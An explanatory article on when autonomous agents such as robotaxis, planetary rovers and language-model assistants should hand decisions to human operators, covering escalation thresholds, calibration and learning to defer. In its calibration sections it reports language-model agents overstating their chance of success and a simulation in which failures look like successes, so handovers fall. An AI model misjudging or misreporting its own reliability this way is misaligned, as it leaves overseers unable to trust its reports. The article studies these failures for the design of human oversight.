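# When autonomous agents should hand control to humans in critical situations

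## What a handover is and why its timing is hard

A handover is the transfer of a decision, or of continuous control, from an autonomous agent to a human. An autonomous agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions without a human directing each step, such as a driverless car, a planetary rover, or a software assistant that manages somebody's calendar. Engineers have worked since the 1960s on how to divide control between such systems and people. The question now matters daily to companies that run driverless cars and to anyone who lets a language model act on their behalf.

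Waymo, a US robotaxi company, has its cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, so in principle a car can cross the junction by itself when its turn comes. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the car may occasionally send a "confirmation check" to a person in a remote centre first. That person is the operator, the human who may receive a handover, whether on the spot or remotely. (Companies often call their remote staff "agents", but in the research literature the agent is the machine.) These checks can cause delays. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and Fortune (2025) described cars that had stopped in the middle of junctions while other traffic swerved around them.

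A situation is critical when the stakes are high, time is short and a mistake is hard to undo. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that got in the way of an ambulance in Austin, Texas. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance crew looked for another route, and police said there were no serious consequences, but nobody could have known that when the car stopped. A calendar assistant that puts a routine appointment in the wrong slot is not in a critical situation, because it can move the appointment back.

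The time available for a handover depends on the field. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner warns pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach of another aircraft and is designed for them to respond within five. A car's forward-collision warning gives the driver a few seconds at most. Some decisions leave no time for a handover, so robotaxi companies have the car handle emergency braking and swerving itself and send remote staff only questions that can wait a little.

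### What can pass to the human

The smallest handover an agent can make is to ask a human a question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones and asks a human operator which lane they close. The operator can look at live camera feeds, rewind them, and study a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, while the car remains in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo insists in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the operator's reply is advice, which the driving system may use or reject.

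But a human's advice can have the same effect as an order. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote operator in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" It had correctly stayed stopped until then, but the operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. No crash followed.

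In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and the replies describe several other arrangements. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, allows its staff to give only information and advice. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, which runs shuttles and robotaxis, staff may also approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. Approving a proposal is a narrower job than answering an open question, since the agent has already done the planning and the human only has to judge the result, but it also encourages the human to agree quickly.

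An agent hands over a whole decision when the human operator works out what to do. Tesla's letter says that its operators may change a car's path or destination when the car asks for help. Waymo's operators can propose a path in the most complicated cases, but the car checks it before moving. The company has published a video in which a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. That check worked because the car could detect the cyclist itself. It is much weaker protection in a case like the school bus, where the car had asked about the very question it could not settle. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, makes a related complaint that the school-bus incident casts doubt on assurances from all seven companies that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

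The most an agent can hand over is continuous control, where the operator steers, brakes and accelerates until the agent takes the task back. Nearly every company told the senator's office that its staff do not drive remotely. Tesla allows it as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it in person. An operator may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may not exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

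These forms place very different demands on the operator. An operator can tell from a glance at one picture which lane a row of cones closes. Steering the car requires a current view of everything around it, a fast connection and some feel for how it responds. Human and machine can also work on one task together. An astronaut might drive a rover by hand while its software prevents a rollover or a flat battery, or take over only the camera and leave the driving to the software.

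### Aims that pull against each other

Operators are not always free, instantly informed or right, so an agent cannot rely on asking them about everything. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the conflict this creates. To get the best decision, an agent should hand over control whenever the human is better placed to decide. But interruptions burden the human, who may also be unable to reply, so the agent should hand over as seldom as possible.

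Robotaxi fleets face both pressures. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, so most cars had to run without human help most of the time. Yet the company also told the senator that a car may send a request as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed. It introduced its confirmation checks at dark signals out of caution early in the service, and has since been revising them to suit a larger fleet. All seven companies declined to tell the senator's office how often their cars send requests, so outsiders cannot judge how well any of them balances the two pressures.

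Timing makes the conflict worse. An early request is often unnecessary. Waymo says in its letter that the driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before a human has answered. A late request leaves the operator little time to understand an unfamiliar scene and act. The agent must also decide when to ask without knowing how long a reply will take or whether one will come.

When agents work as a team, handovers also have to keep their work coordinated. If one agent is waiting for a human who has lost contact, the others must wait too or go ahead without it, and the joint task may fail even if the human's answer would have been a good one. Letting the agent decide for itself avoids the delay but risks a poor decision with serious consequences. Scerri and colleagues blamed such failures on a rigid, one-time choice between acting and asking, and proposed planned sequences of transfers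 of control instead. Robotaxis can depend on one another too. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so clearing the street could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote help treats each car as a separate case.

### From undersea manipulators to language models

The older name for much of this is supervisory control. It grew out of 1960s research on lunar vehicles and manipulators, which people on Earth could not practically steer directly because of the long delay between giving an order and seeing its effect. The solution was to have a computer at the remote end handle moment-to-moment control while a human set short-range goals, watched, and stepped in when necessary. This arrangement spread to power plants, factories and cockpits, but it also created a new problem.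 The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the field's best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the human always (level 7), only on request (level 8), or only if it determines that it should (level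 9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the human. May Mobility's approvals are at about level 5.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The airliner's collision-avoidance system does the first three and leaves the climb or descent to the pilots. This framework is useful for describing a machine, but it cannot be used to determine when the division of labour should change. A division that suits a fresh operator on a quiet day may no longer be suitable eight hours later.

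The response was adjustable autonomy, a design in which an agent changes how much it decides alone according to the situation. An early NASA paper, *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998), describes such a design for a crewed base where a radio signal to Earth and back could take up to 40 minutes and crew time would be scarce. A user, another system or the agent itself could change the level of autonomy during operation. That level included how complex a command the machine can accept, how many of its subsystems run by themselves, when it may override a human, and how long it can go unattended. For example, a rover told to find signs of layering in a rock needs more autonomy than one told to drive ten metres straight ahead.

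The NASA group wanted human intervention to be always possible and seldom necessary. Their engineering reason, which still holds for robotaxis, was that a system that can call on a human for help is simpler to build than one that can handle every situation it might meet. They left the rule for calling fairly open. By the time Scerri and colleagues surveyed the field, some researchers had agents hand over when the expected benefit exceeded that of acting alone, and others went by the agent's uncertainty, the harm a mistake could do, or whether the agent could make the decision at all. These rules can conflict when an agent is very unsure about something trivial, or nearly certain about something that would be disastrous to get wrong.

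In 2026, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, from the research community around AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, returned to the subject with language models in mind. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* observes that people now give agents long tasks and specify the outcome far more clearly than what the agent may do to achieve it. Its example is a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. The assistant may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and the user has probably never said so. If it asks about everything, it is of little use, but if it never asks, it will eventually do something the user would not have allowed.

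Always requiring human approval does not solve this problem. Repeated requests wear people down, and escalating a problem achieves little if the person who receives it lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. An agent must therefore choose between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control, while allowing for slow replies and actions already under way. Mirsky and colleagues regard these as established problems in adjustable autonomy and criticise language-model researchers for neglecting the earlier work.

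They expect the old methods to need adapting. A decision model for a modern agent would have to cover permissions, uncertain results from software tools, whether an action can be reversed, and whether a human is available. Guarantees that hold inside a formal model may also fail if the agent misreads a sentence. They propose reviving these methods as a research agenda, and their case rests more on similarities between the old and new problems than on trials with language-model agents.

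### The order of a designer's work

A designer first has to decide how much a handover must gain to outweigh its drawbacks. Without that criterion, measurements of the agent or the operator are of little use, because nobody can say how good is good enough. The designer then has to estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong in the case at hand, and whether the operator can grasp the situation and respond in time. The operator may not respond at all, so the designer next has to plan what happens in that case.

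With that in place for one agent and one operator, the designer can turn to teams. The designer has to find the decisions about joint work that need a human even though no single agent is unsure of its own part. Those requests compete with all the others for the same few operators, so somebody must ration the operators' attention. The agents also need rules for handling answers that conflict or are wrong. Testing comes last because it has to cover the whole arrangement, including the people. The car in Austin drove past the children even though it had stopped for the bus and sent a sensible question to a human who was there to answer it.

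## Setting the criterion for one agent and one operator

A designer must give an agent a rule for deciding when to ask for help. Scerri and colleagues found four such rules in earlier research, based on expected value, uncertainty, possible harm and missing capability. Each rule is associated with particular machines, and looking at those machines helps explain where it works.

### Four older rules

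The expected-value rule is easiest to see in LookOut, a calendar program that Eric Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut reads the email a user has just opened and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something. The user may or may not want help, and the program may or may not give it, so the designer assigns a value to each of four outcomes. If unwanted help does harm H and wanted help brings benefit B, LookOut should act by itself when the probability is above H/(H + B). If unwanted help does three times as much harm as wanted help does good, that threshold is 75%.

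Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than doing what the user wanted, so asking is best when the probability that the user wants the action falls in a middle range. LookOut acts when the probability is above that range and does nothing when it is below. The thresholds also vary with circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut requires a higher probability before opening one.

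This rule is attractive because it puts confidence, stakes and the nuisance of interruption on one scale, but somebody has to supply all the values. It also assumes the operator will answer promptly. If nobody replied, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, which is harmless in a calendar program. Scerri and colleagues showed that when delay is itself harmful, the best choice between acting and asking can change.

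The paper they cite for the rule, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first published in 1999), addresses the narrower question of when a computer should tell its user about a new email. It should do so when the expected loss from the user reading the message later is greater than the loss from interrupting them now. For example, if a message loses 2 units of value a minute and the user would otherwise look in half an hour, the computer should interrupt if doing so loses less than 60 units. The human deals with the message either way, so the paper does not compare a human's judgment with a machine's. It does show that the loss from a handover depends on what the human is doing at the time, which Horvitz and colleagues proposed to infer from calendars, typing and the sounds in the room.

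An agent that decides when to hand over control by uncertainty alone needs much less information. Scerri and colleagues credit this rule to James Gunderson and Worthy Martin, whose agent had to give up control whenever its uncertainty was high. The rule suits work in which all mistakes are about equally serious, because only their probability then varies. When some mistakes are much worse than others, it leads the agent to treat a trivial doubt like a dangerous one. In a later paper, *The effects of uncertainty on plan success*, Gunderson and Martin (2000) simulated repair robots with inaccurate sensors, unexpected events and failures of movement and grip. These kinds of uncertainty affected the robots' success in fundamentally different ways, and trying again helped a good deal. A robot that called a human whenever it was unsure would therefore also ask for help with many failed grips that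 a second attempt would have fixed.

The rule about serious harm requires even a confident agent to ask a human when a mistake could be disastrous, so the designer need not trust the agent's confidence. Scerri and colleagues attribute this rule to the NASA group's work on Mars systems, but only some of the examples in that paper support it. In it, Dorais and colleagues describe a rover that may override a human's command if the command would cause harm. They also report a simulation in which a spacecraft's main engine overheated as it began to brake at Saturn. The onboard system shut the engine down, started a backup it had already prepared, and made a new plan. Earth was too far away to ask, and waiting for a human would have lost the mission. Serious harm is therefore a reason to hand over control only if the human can do better in the time available.

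The simplest reason for an agent to ask a human for help is that it cannot do part of the task itself. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes an assistant that helped a manager route trains between American cities. Its planner could handle only stretches of fewer than four hops, a limit the researchers imposed so that the manager and the system would have to talk. When the manager wanted to get from Atlanta to Syracuse, the system asked for a route. Similarly, the life-support software in one of NASA's closed-chamber tests asked engineers for laboratory results that no sensor could provide. Such handovers are uncontroversial because the agent cannot continue without them.

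However, an agent may be able to decide and still decide badly. TRAINS-95 picked a path at random for short stretches, and one of its routes ran through Toledo, where bad weather added five hours. A language model can produce an answer to almost any question, so an agent built on one would seldom hand over control under this rule.

An expected-value calculation can include the other three considerations. Uncertainty is the probability of a mistake, harm is how bad that mistake would be, and an agent that lacks the ability to decide has almost no chance of being right. This is the main reason to start from expected value, even if the designer later adds exceptions.

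### Deriving the escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, reduce the calculation to two costs. A wrong decision by the agent costs c_w, and a handover costs c_l, the value of the human's time and effort. A correct decision by the agent costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Handing over costs c_l whatever happens, because in this model the human always gets the answer right. The agent should therefore hand over when

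c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the escalation threshold. The agent should hand the decision over when its probability of being right is below this threshold.

In this example, an error costs 400 and a handover costs 100. An agent that is 90% likely to be right has an expected loss of 40 if it acts, so it should act. At 60%, the expected loss is 160, so it should hand over control. The threshold is 75%, where the expected loss equals the cost of a handover. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 4 and 1 would give the same threshold. If the cost of an error rises to 2,000 and a handover still costs 100, the threshold rises to 95%.

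C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, published this rule in 1957 and 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. Engineers call it Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a classifier whose penalty for declining is a fifth of its penalty for an error, so it should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that in a two-way choice, declining is pointless if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error, because even a random guess is right half the time.

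In *Removable Defects* (2026), the threshold depends on the stakes, so engineers should not hard-code it. A robotaxi that uses 75% on an empty industrial road should use a different threshold beside a school.

All of this depends on p being accurate. The survey warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates from data, as they nearly always are in practice. *Removable Defects* also cites a proof that, for an agent of limited ability, the best rule may not be a cut-off on its own confidence, and a separate detector has to decide when to call for help. Language models differ widely in how much confidence they require before acting, so a designer cannot assume that a model applies the right threshold.

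### When the human can be wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju can treat the human as always right because they define the right answer as the human's preference. That makes sense for one of their tests, in which a model predicts which of two films a person would rate more highly. It is more doubtful for their loan data, which record what the lender decided, not whether the decision was sound. It does not work for questions of fact. For example, the operator who told the Waymo car in Austin that the school bus had no active signals was mistaken.

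Suppose instead that the human is right with probability q. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do not consider this case, and the formula that follows is an extension of theirs made here. A handover now costs the human's time plus the expected cost of the human's mistakes, or c_l + (1 − q) × c_w. The agent should hand over when this is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which gives

p < q − c_l/c_w.

With the same costs of 400 and 100 and a human who is right 95% of the time, a handover has an expected cost of 100 + 0.05 × 400 = 120. Acting alone has the same expected cost when the agent is 70% likely to be right, so the threshold falls from 75% to 70%. The next table gives the thresholds for other cost ratios.

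| Cost of an error divided by cost of a handover | Threshold if the human is always right | Threshold if the human is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | 98% | 93% |

The columns always differ by five points, which matters when the stakes are very high. If the human never errs, higher stakes push the threshold towards 100%, and the agent asks about nearly everything. If the human is right 95% of the time, the threshold cannot pass 95%. An agent that is right more often than its operator gains nothing by asking, however serious a mistake would be.

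The value of q has to be the operator's chance of being right in the case at hand. Suppose the agent is 60% likely to be right about a foggy camera picture, and the operator is right 95% of the time overall but only 65% of the time on pictures like this one. The overall figure gives a threshold of 70%, so the agent would hand over. The 65% figure gives the correct threshold of 40%, so the agent should keep the decision. Acting alone has an expected cost of 160, compared with 240 for a handover. This situation is probably common when the operator sees only the pictures from the car's cameras. The formula also assumes that the operator's answer replaces the agent's and that a mistake costs the same whoever makes it.

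Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that an agent should ask for help when help is likely to improve the result, rather than when it doubts its own answer. In their example, a patient has Alzheimer's disease, but a medical agent confidently diagnoses them as healthy. A rule based on low confidence would not trigger a handover, but a clinician could supply further tests that correct the diagnosis.

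For questions with a checkable answer, they count help as valuable only if the agent was wrong alone and right with help. This leaves out cases in which the agent was right and the human talked it into a mistake. Their scoring would count the exchange in Austin as help that made no difference. The formula with q includes such cases, because q falls whenever the human turns a right answer into a wrong one. The formula seems better for critical decisions, but it needs a figure for the operator's reliability, which few designers have.

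### Delay, irreversible harm and missing prices

The handover cost in the formula covers only the operator's effort. Any losses that build up while the agent waits should be added to it. In the example with the 95% operator, losses of 60 during the wait would lower the threshold from 70% to 55%. Urgency therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence, as happened in the Saturn simulation. However, a single figure for these losses is crude, because the agent does not know in advance how long the human will take.

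The formula also allows only two choices, acting and handing over, but a partial step may be better than either. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. For a car, the equivalent may be to slow down and look again. A step the agent can undo does little harm if it is wrong, so the agent can take it with less confidence than an irreversible step would require.

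Expected cost is a less suitable criterion when the harm could be irreversible. Using it means treating a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 40,000 as equal to a certain loss of 400. That is reasonable for a company making thousands of small decisions, because its losses average out, but much less reasonable if one bad outcome would kill somebody or end the service.

High stakes also push the threshold so close to 100% that designers can't check whether an agent meets it. If a handover costs 100 and an error costs 1,000,000, the threshold is 99.99%, assuming the human is infallible. The designer would have to distinguish an agent that errs twice in 10,000 decisions from one that errs once in 20,000. *Removable Defects* points out that evidence for this is scarce because a well-run system hands over its most dangerous cases and so stops producing catastrophes to learn from. The examples have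 to come from history, simulation or the failures of other systems.

Nobody knows how to put a number on some losses, such as a delay to an ambulance. Two sensible engineers might score the same error as a loss of 1,000 and 10,000. If a handover counts as a loss of 100, the threshold for acting is a 90% chance of being right under the first estimate and 99% under the second. An agent that is 95% likely to be right would therefore act under the first and hand over control under the second.

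Kiyani and colleagues propose a method that does not require the designer to decide how much each error matters. The designer limits how often the agent may fail to ask for help when help would have mattered, and an algorithm keeps to that limit with as few requests as it can. Since the agent learns whether help would have mattered only if it asks, the algorithm also makes some requests at random. In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the algorithm asked for help far less often than the model did on its own, without missing more of the cases where help mattered. Some of this help came from software tools rather than people. The basic version also treats all missed cases equally, so a missed chance to correct a diagnosis counts the same as a missed chance to correct a database query. A designer would need to set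 a stricter limit for critical decisions, and would then have to decide how much they matter after all.

### Decisions reserved for people

Some people would reserve certain decisions for humans even if an agent would make them better. The moral case is that a decision can belong to somebody. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, even if the surgeon is far better at choosing the operation. Similarly, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, even when the machine is more accurate than a human.

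The formula cannot produce a fixed rule of this kind. However high the cost of an error, the threshold never rises above q, so error costs cannot justify handing a decision to a human who is less reliable than the agent. Anyone who believes a human should still decide, for instance about the use of lethal force, has to argue from consent, responsibility or rights. The same is true of small decisions. Even if a calendar assistant can predict with 99% accuracy whether its user would agree to cancel an important meeting, it still doesn't have the user's permission to cancel it.

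Defenders of calculation can reply that every rule implies a trade-off, even if nobody states it. Horvitz notes that a designer who sets a threshold directly is assuming some set of values. If a handover carries a loss of 100 and the human never errs, a threshold of 99% implies a loss of 10,000 for an error. A fixed rule that reserves decisions for the human also involves a trade-off. If the agent is right 99% of the time and the human 95%, reserving 1,000 decisions for the human means about 50 mistakes instead of 10. People may be willing to accept 40 more mistakes in return for consent or accountability, but they ought to know they are making that trade.

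There is also an argument against assigning a numerical value to everything. Ferguson and colleagues observed that human planners may follow principles that are hard or impossible to quantify. When TRAINS-95 warned of the five-hour delay at Toledo, the manager accepted the delay without giving a reason, and the system could continue with that choice without having a value for the delay.

An assessor can check fixed rules without trusting the agent's estimate of its own reliability, but the agent still has to recognise when a rule applies. If a car may pass a loading school bus only with a human's permission, the car has to detect that the bus is loading, which the car in Austin could not do with certainty. Reserving the decision for its operator would not have helped either. A rule to stay stopped whenever a bus might be loading would have worked better, though some cars would have waited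 behind parked buses.

A designer also can't count on a language model to leave moral decisions to humans by itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models dilemmas in which a driverless car must choose whom to save. The models handed over between 68% and 100% of them, so the one that handed over least often still decided about three in ten itself. The researchers consider handing over suitable for questions with no objectively correct answer. Ordinary uncertainty may also explain it. Even with a statistical hint, the models predicted people's choices correctly only 61% to 70% of the time, below the 75% threshold in the earlier example. If a decision must stay with a human, the software around the model has to enforce that. Scerri and colleagues did something similar when they let users forbid or require particular actions by their agents.

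The two approaches can be combined by applying the fixed rules first and using the threshold for decisions they don't cover. Fixed rules make most sense for decisions that belong to a particular person, and for irreversible ones where nobody can verify the agent's reliability. In both cases the agent needs something safe to do until the human answers. A loan applicant can usually wait a day for a human to review the file, but a spacecraft that has to brake into orbit cannot wait for an answer from Earth. If a rule reserved that decision for humans, the spacecraft would fly past the planet.

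## Estimating when the agent is likely to be wrong

Unless a fixed rule reserves a decision for people, the agent has to compare its chance of being right with the escalation threshold, so it needs a good estimate of that chance. Calibration is how closely the probabilities an agent states match how often it is right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gives itself an 80% chance of being right on each. It is well calibrated if 800 turn out to be right, and overconfident by 15 percentage points if only 650 do.

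If an error counts as a loss of 400, a handover counts as a loss of 100, and the human never errs, the agent should hand over whenever its confidence is below 75%. This agent's confidence is always above that threshold, so it acts alone all 1,000 times. If it is right only 65% of the time, its expected loss is 140 per decision, compared with 100 if it had handed every decision over.

### Bias and confident errors

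DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in an agent's confidence has the same effect as a wrong threshold. Suppose an agent should hand over when its chance of being right is below 75%. If it always overstates that chance by 15 points, it hands over only when the true chance is below 60%, and wrongly keeps the decisions between 60% and 75%. If it always understates the chance by 10 points, it hands over whenever the true chance is below 85%, and so bothers the operator with decisions it could have made. The expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

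A designer who knew how overconfident an agent was could correct for it by requiring a stated probability of 90%. But the bias usually differs between kinds of cases, so a single correction improves decisions in some and worsens them in others.

Besides being well calibrated, a useful estimate has to be lower for the cases the agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time on half its cases and 62% of the time on the rest, but states 80% for all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 80% of the time overall, yet it never hands over, even though acting alone on the harder half has an expected cost of 152.

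Confident errors are the hardest to catch. If an agent is 97% confident in a wrong decision, a rule to hand over whenever confidence falls below 95% will miss the mistake. A threshold of 98% would catch it, but the agent would then also hand over every sound decision it was 97% sure of. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) simulated an agent that could pass difficult questions to a stronger one, then made some of its failed attempts look exactly like successful ones. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, the share of correct answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases handed over fell from 47% to 37%. An operator might therefore mistake a drop in handovers for an improvement when the agent has become worse at noticing its mistakes.

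### How well language models judge themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. They used five sets of recorded human decisions. Three were the film choices, loan decisions and driving dilemmas described earlier. In the other two, the models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings and whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. The main results exclude the driving dilemmas.

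Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand over. The researchers varied the hints to plot how often each model handed over at each level of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to the results to find what they call the model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half the time.

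The implicit thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over more than half its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Size and family did not predict the threshold, since GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. These thresholds are defaults, not mistakes, because the researchers had not yet told the models how bad an error or a handover would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else could end up with an agent that almost never hands decisions to a human.

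The study inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hints and measuring how often it handed over. If a model handed over as often as it had when the hint implied 90% accuracy, its own estimate was taken to be about 90%. This measure is indirect and assumes that a model's own estimate affects its handovers in the same way a hint does. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments.

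The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a handover, so a model should act only if its chance of being right is above 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and handing over.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
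| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning by itself improved Qwen3.5-9B's predictions but not its decisions about when to hand over. It handed over less often, so it acted alone too often. To decide better, it needed both the costs and time to reason about them.

Training Qwen3.5-9B further, on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint and then worked through the expected-cost comparison, did better still. The model made the right choice 100% of the time on all four main datasets, including the film choices, which were not in its training. Without the hint, it was right about 84% of the time on the hotel and loan cases. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error cost four times as much as a handover, so that the exact accuracy mattered,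 it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training can therefore teach a model the rule fairly easily, but supplying a trustworthy p is much harder, and a car facing an unfamiliar junction has no hint that gives it.

Tests of some models newer than these eight also found overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a test in which agents estimated the chance that finished work on 100 demanding programming tasks was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. If the threshold for acting alone were 75%, an agent with Gemini's average estimate would act alone on work that fails nearly four times out of five.

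Models also overestimate their chance of success before they start a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model did this on command-line tasks. The gap was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell. This is a problem in critical situations, which tend to be hard.

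*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested on 1,140 short Python tasks was overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The best models of late 2026 may be better calibrated than any of these, but a designer would have to measure that on the work the agent will do.

### Training the handover and calibrating it on past cases

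Since an agent's stated confidence is unreliable, engineers have looked for other ways to trigger a handover. In one method, learning to defer, a model passes uncertain cases to an expert whose decision replaces its own, as Kiyani and colleagues summarise it. The designer first collects past cases, each with the right answer and the answer a human gave, then trains the model to either choose an answer or hand the case over. The training penalises the model for its own mistakes when it answers and for the human's mistakes when it hands over. The designer can also add a penalty for using the human's time.

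The model thus learns to hand over where the human does better and to improve most where the human is weak. In terms of the earlier formula, it learns about q as well as p. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a training method that provably reaches the best possible handover rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Real datasets are limited and contain few disasters. The rule also fits only the humans whose answers are in the data. If those people studied sharp photographs at leisure and the real operator gets ten seconds of blurred video, the model will hand over cases it should keep.

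Conformal prediction sets a cut-off using the agent's past performance instead of relying on its confidence. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this to robots that plan with a language model. The model lists several possible actions and scores each one. Before deployment, the designer runs it on, say, 99 tasks with known answers and records the right action's score for each. For a target of 90%, the designer ranks these scores from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the cut-off.

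Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. In a new task, the robot keeps every action that scores at least that much. If only one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a human. A robot told to fetch a drink might score the blue mug at 0.60, the red mug at 0.25 and the glass at 0.05. It would keep both mugs as options and ask which one to use.

The robot is guaranteed to keep the right action among its options at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because a model that often gives the right action a low score ends up with a low cut-off, so the robot keeps more actions and asks more questions. But the guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same mix as the tasks used for calibration, so it doesn't cover a robot calibrated in tidy kitchens and then used in a cluttered one.

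The 90% is also an average over all tasks. If five tasks in six are easy, the robot could reach 90% by keeping the right action in 98% of the easy tasks and only 50% of the hard ones. In some failures, it will keep a single wrong action and carry it out without asking. For critical decisions, the designer would need separate calibration data for the dangerous cases, which are the rarest.

The algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues limits how often an agent fails to ask for help that would have mattered. It does not require new tasks to resemble old ones, and it adjusts its cut-off using what it learns each time the agent asks. In their tests, the rate of missed help settled near the target. When the algorithm also learned from the text of each task, the saving in requests seen earlier with Gemini held for all 12 combinations of task and model. The models' confidence was an unreliable guide to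 when to ask, sometimes better than their own choices and sometimes much worse.

However, the guarantee is weak when help rarely matters. If the algorithm asks for help at random in 10% of the cases below its cut-off, and help would have mattered in 1,000 cases so far, the guarantee at 90% confidence still allows the rate of missed help to exceed its target by more than 50 percentage points. A robotaxi company might wait years for 1,000 really dangerous cases.

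### Deciding partway through a task

The methods so far make one decision per case. In a longer task, an agent can gather evidence about its performance as it works. Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right. It starts from the agent's usual success rate and updates the estimate after each step, using signals such as the language model's uncertainty about its next word.

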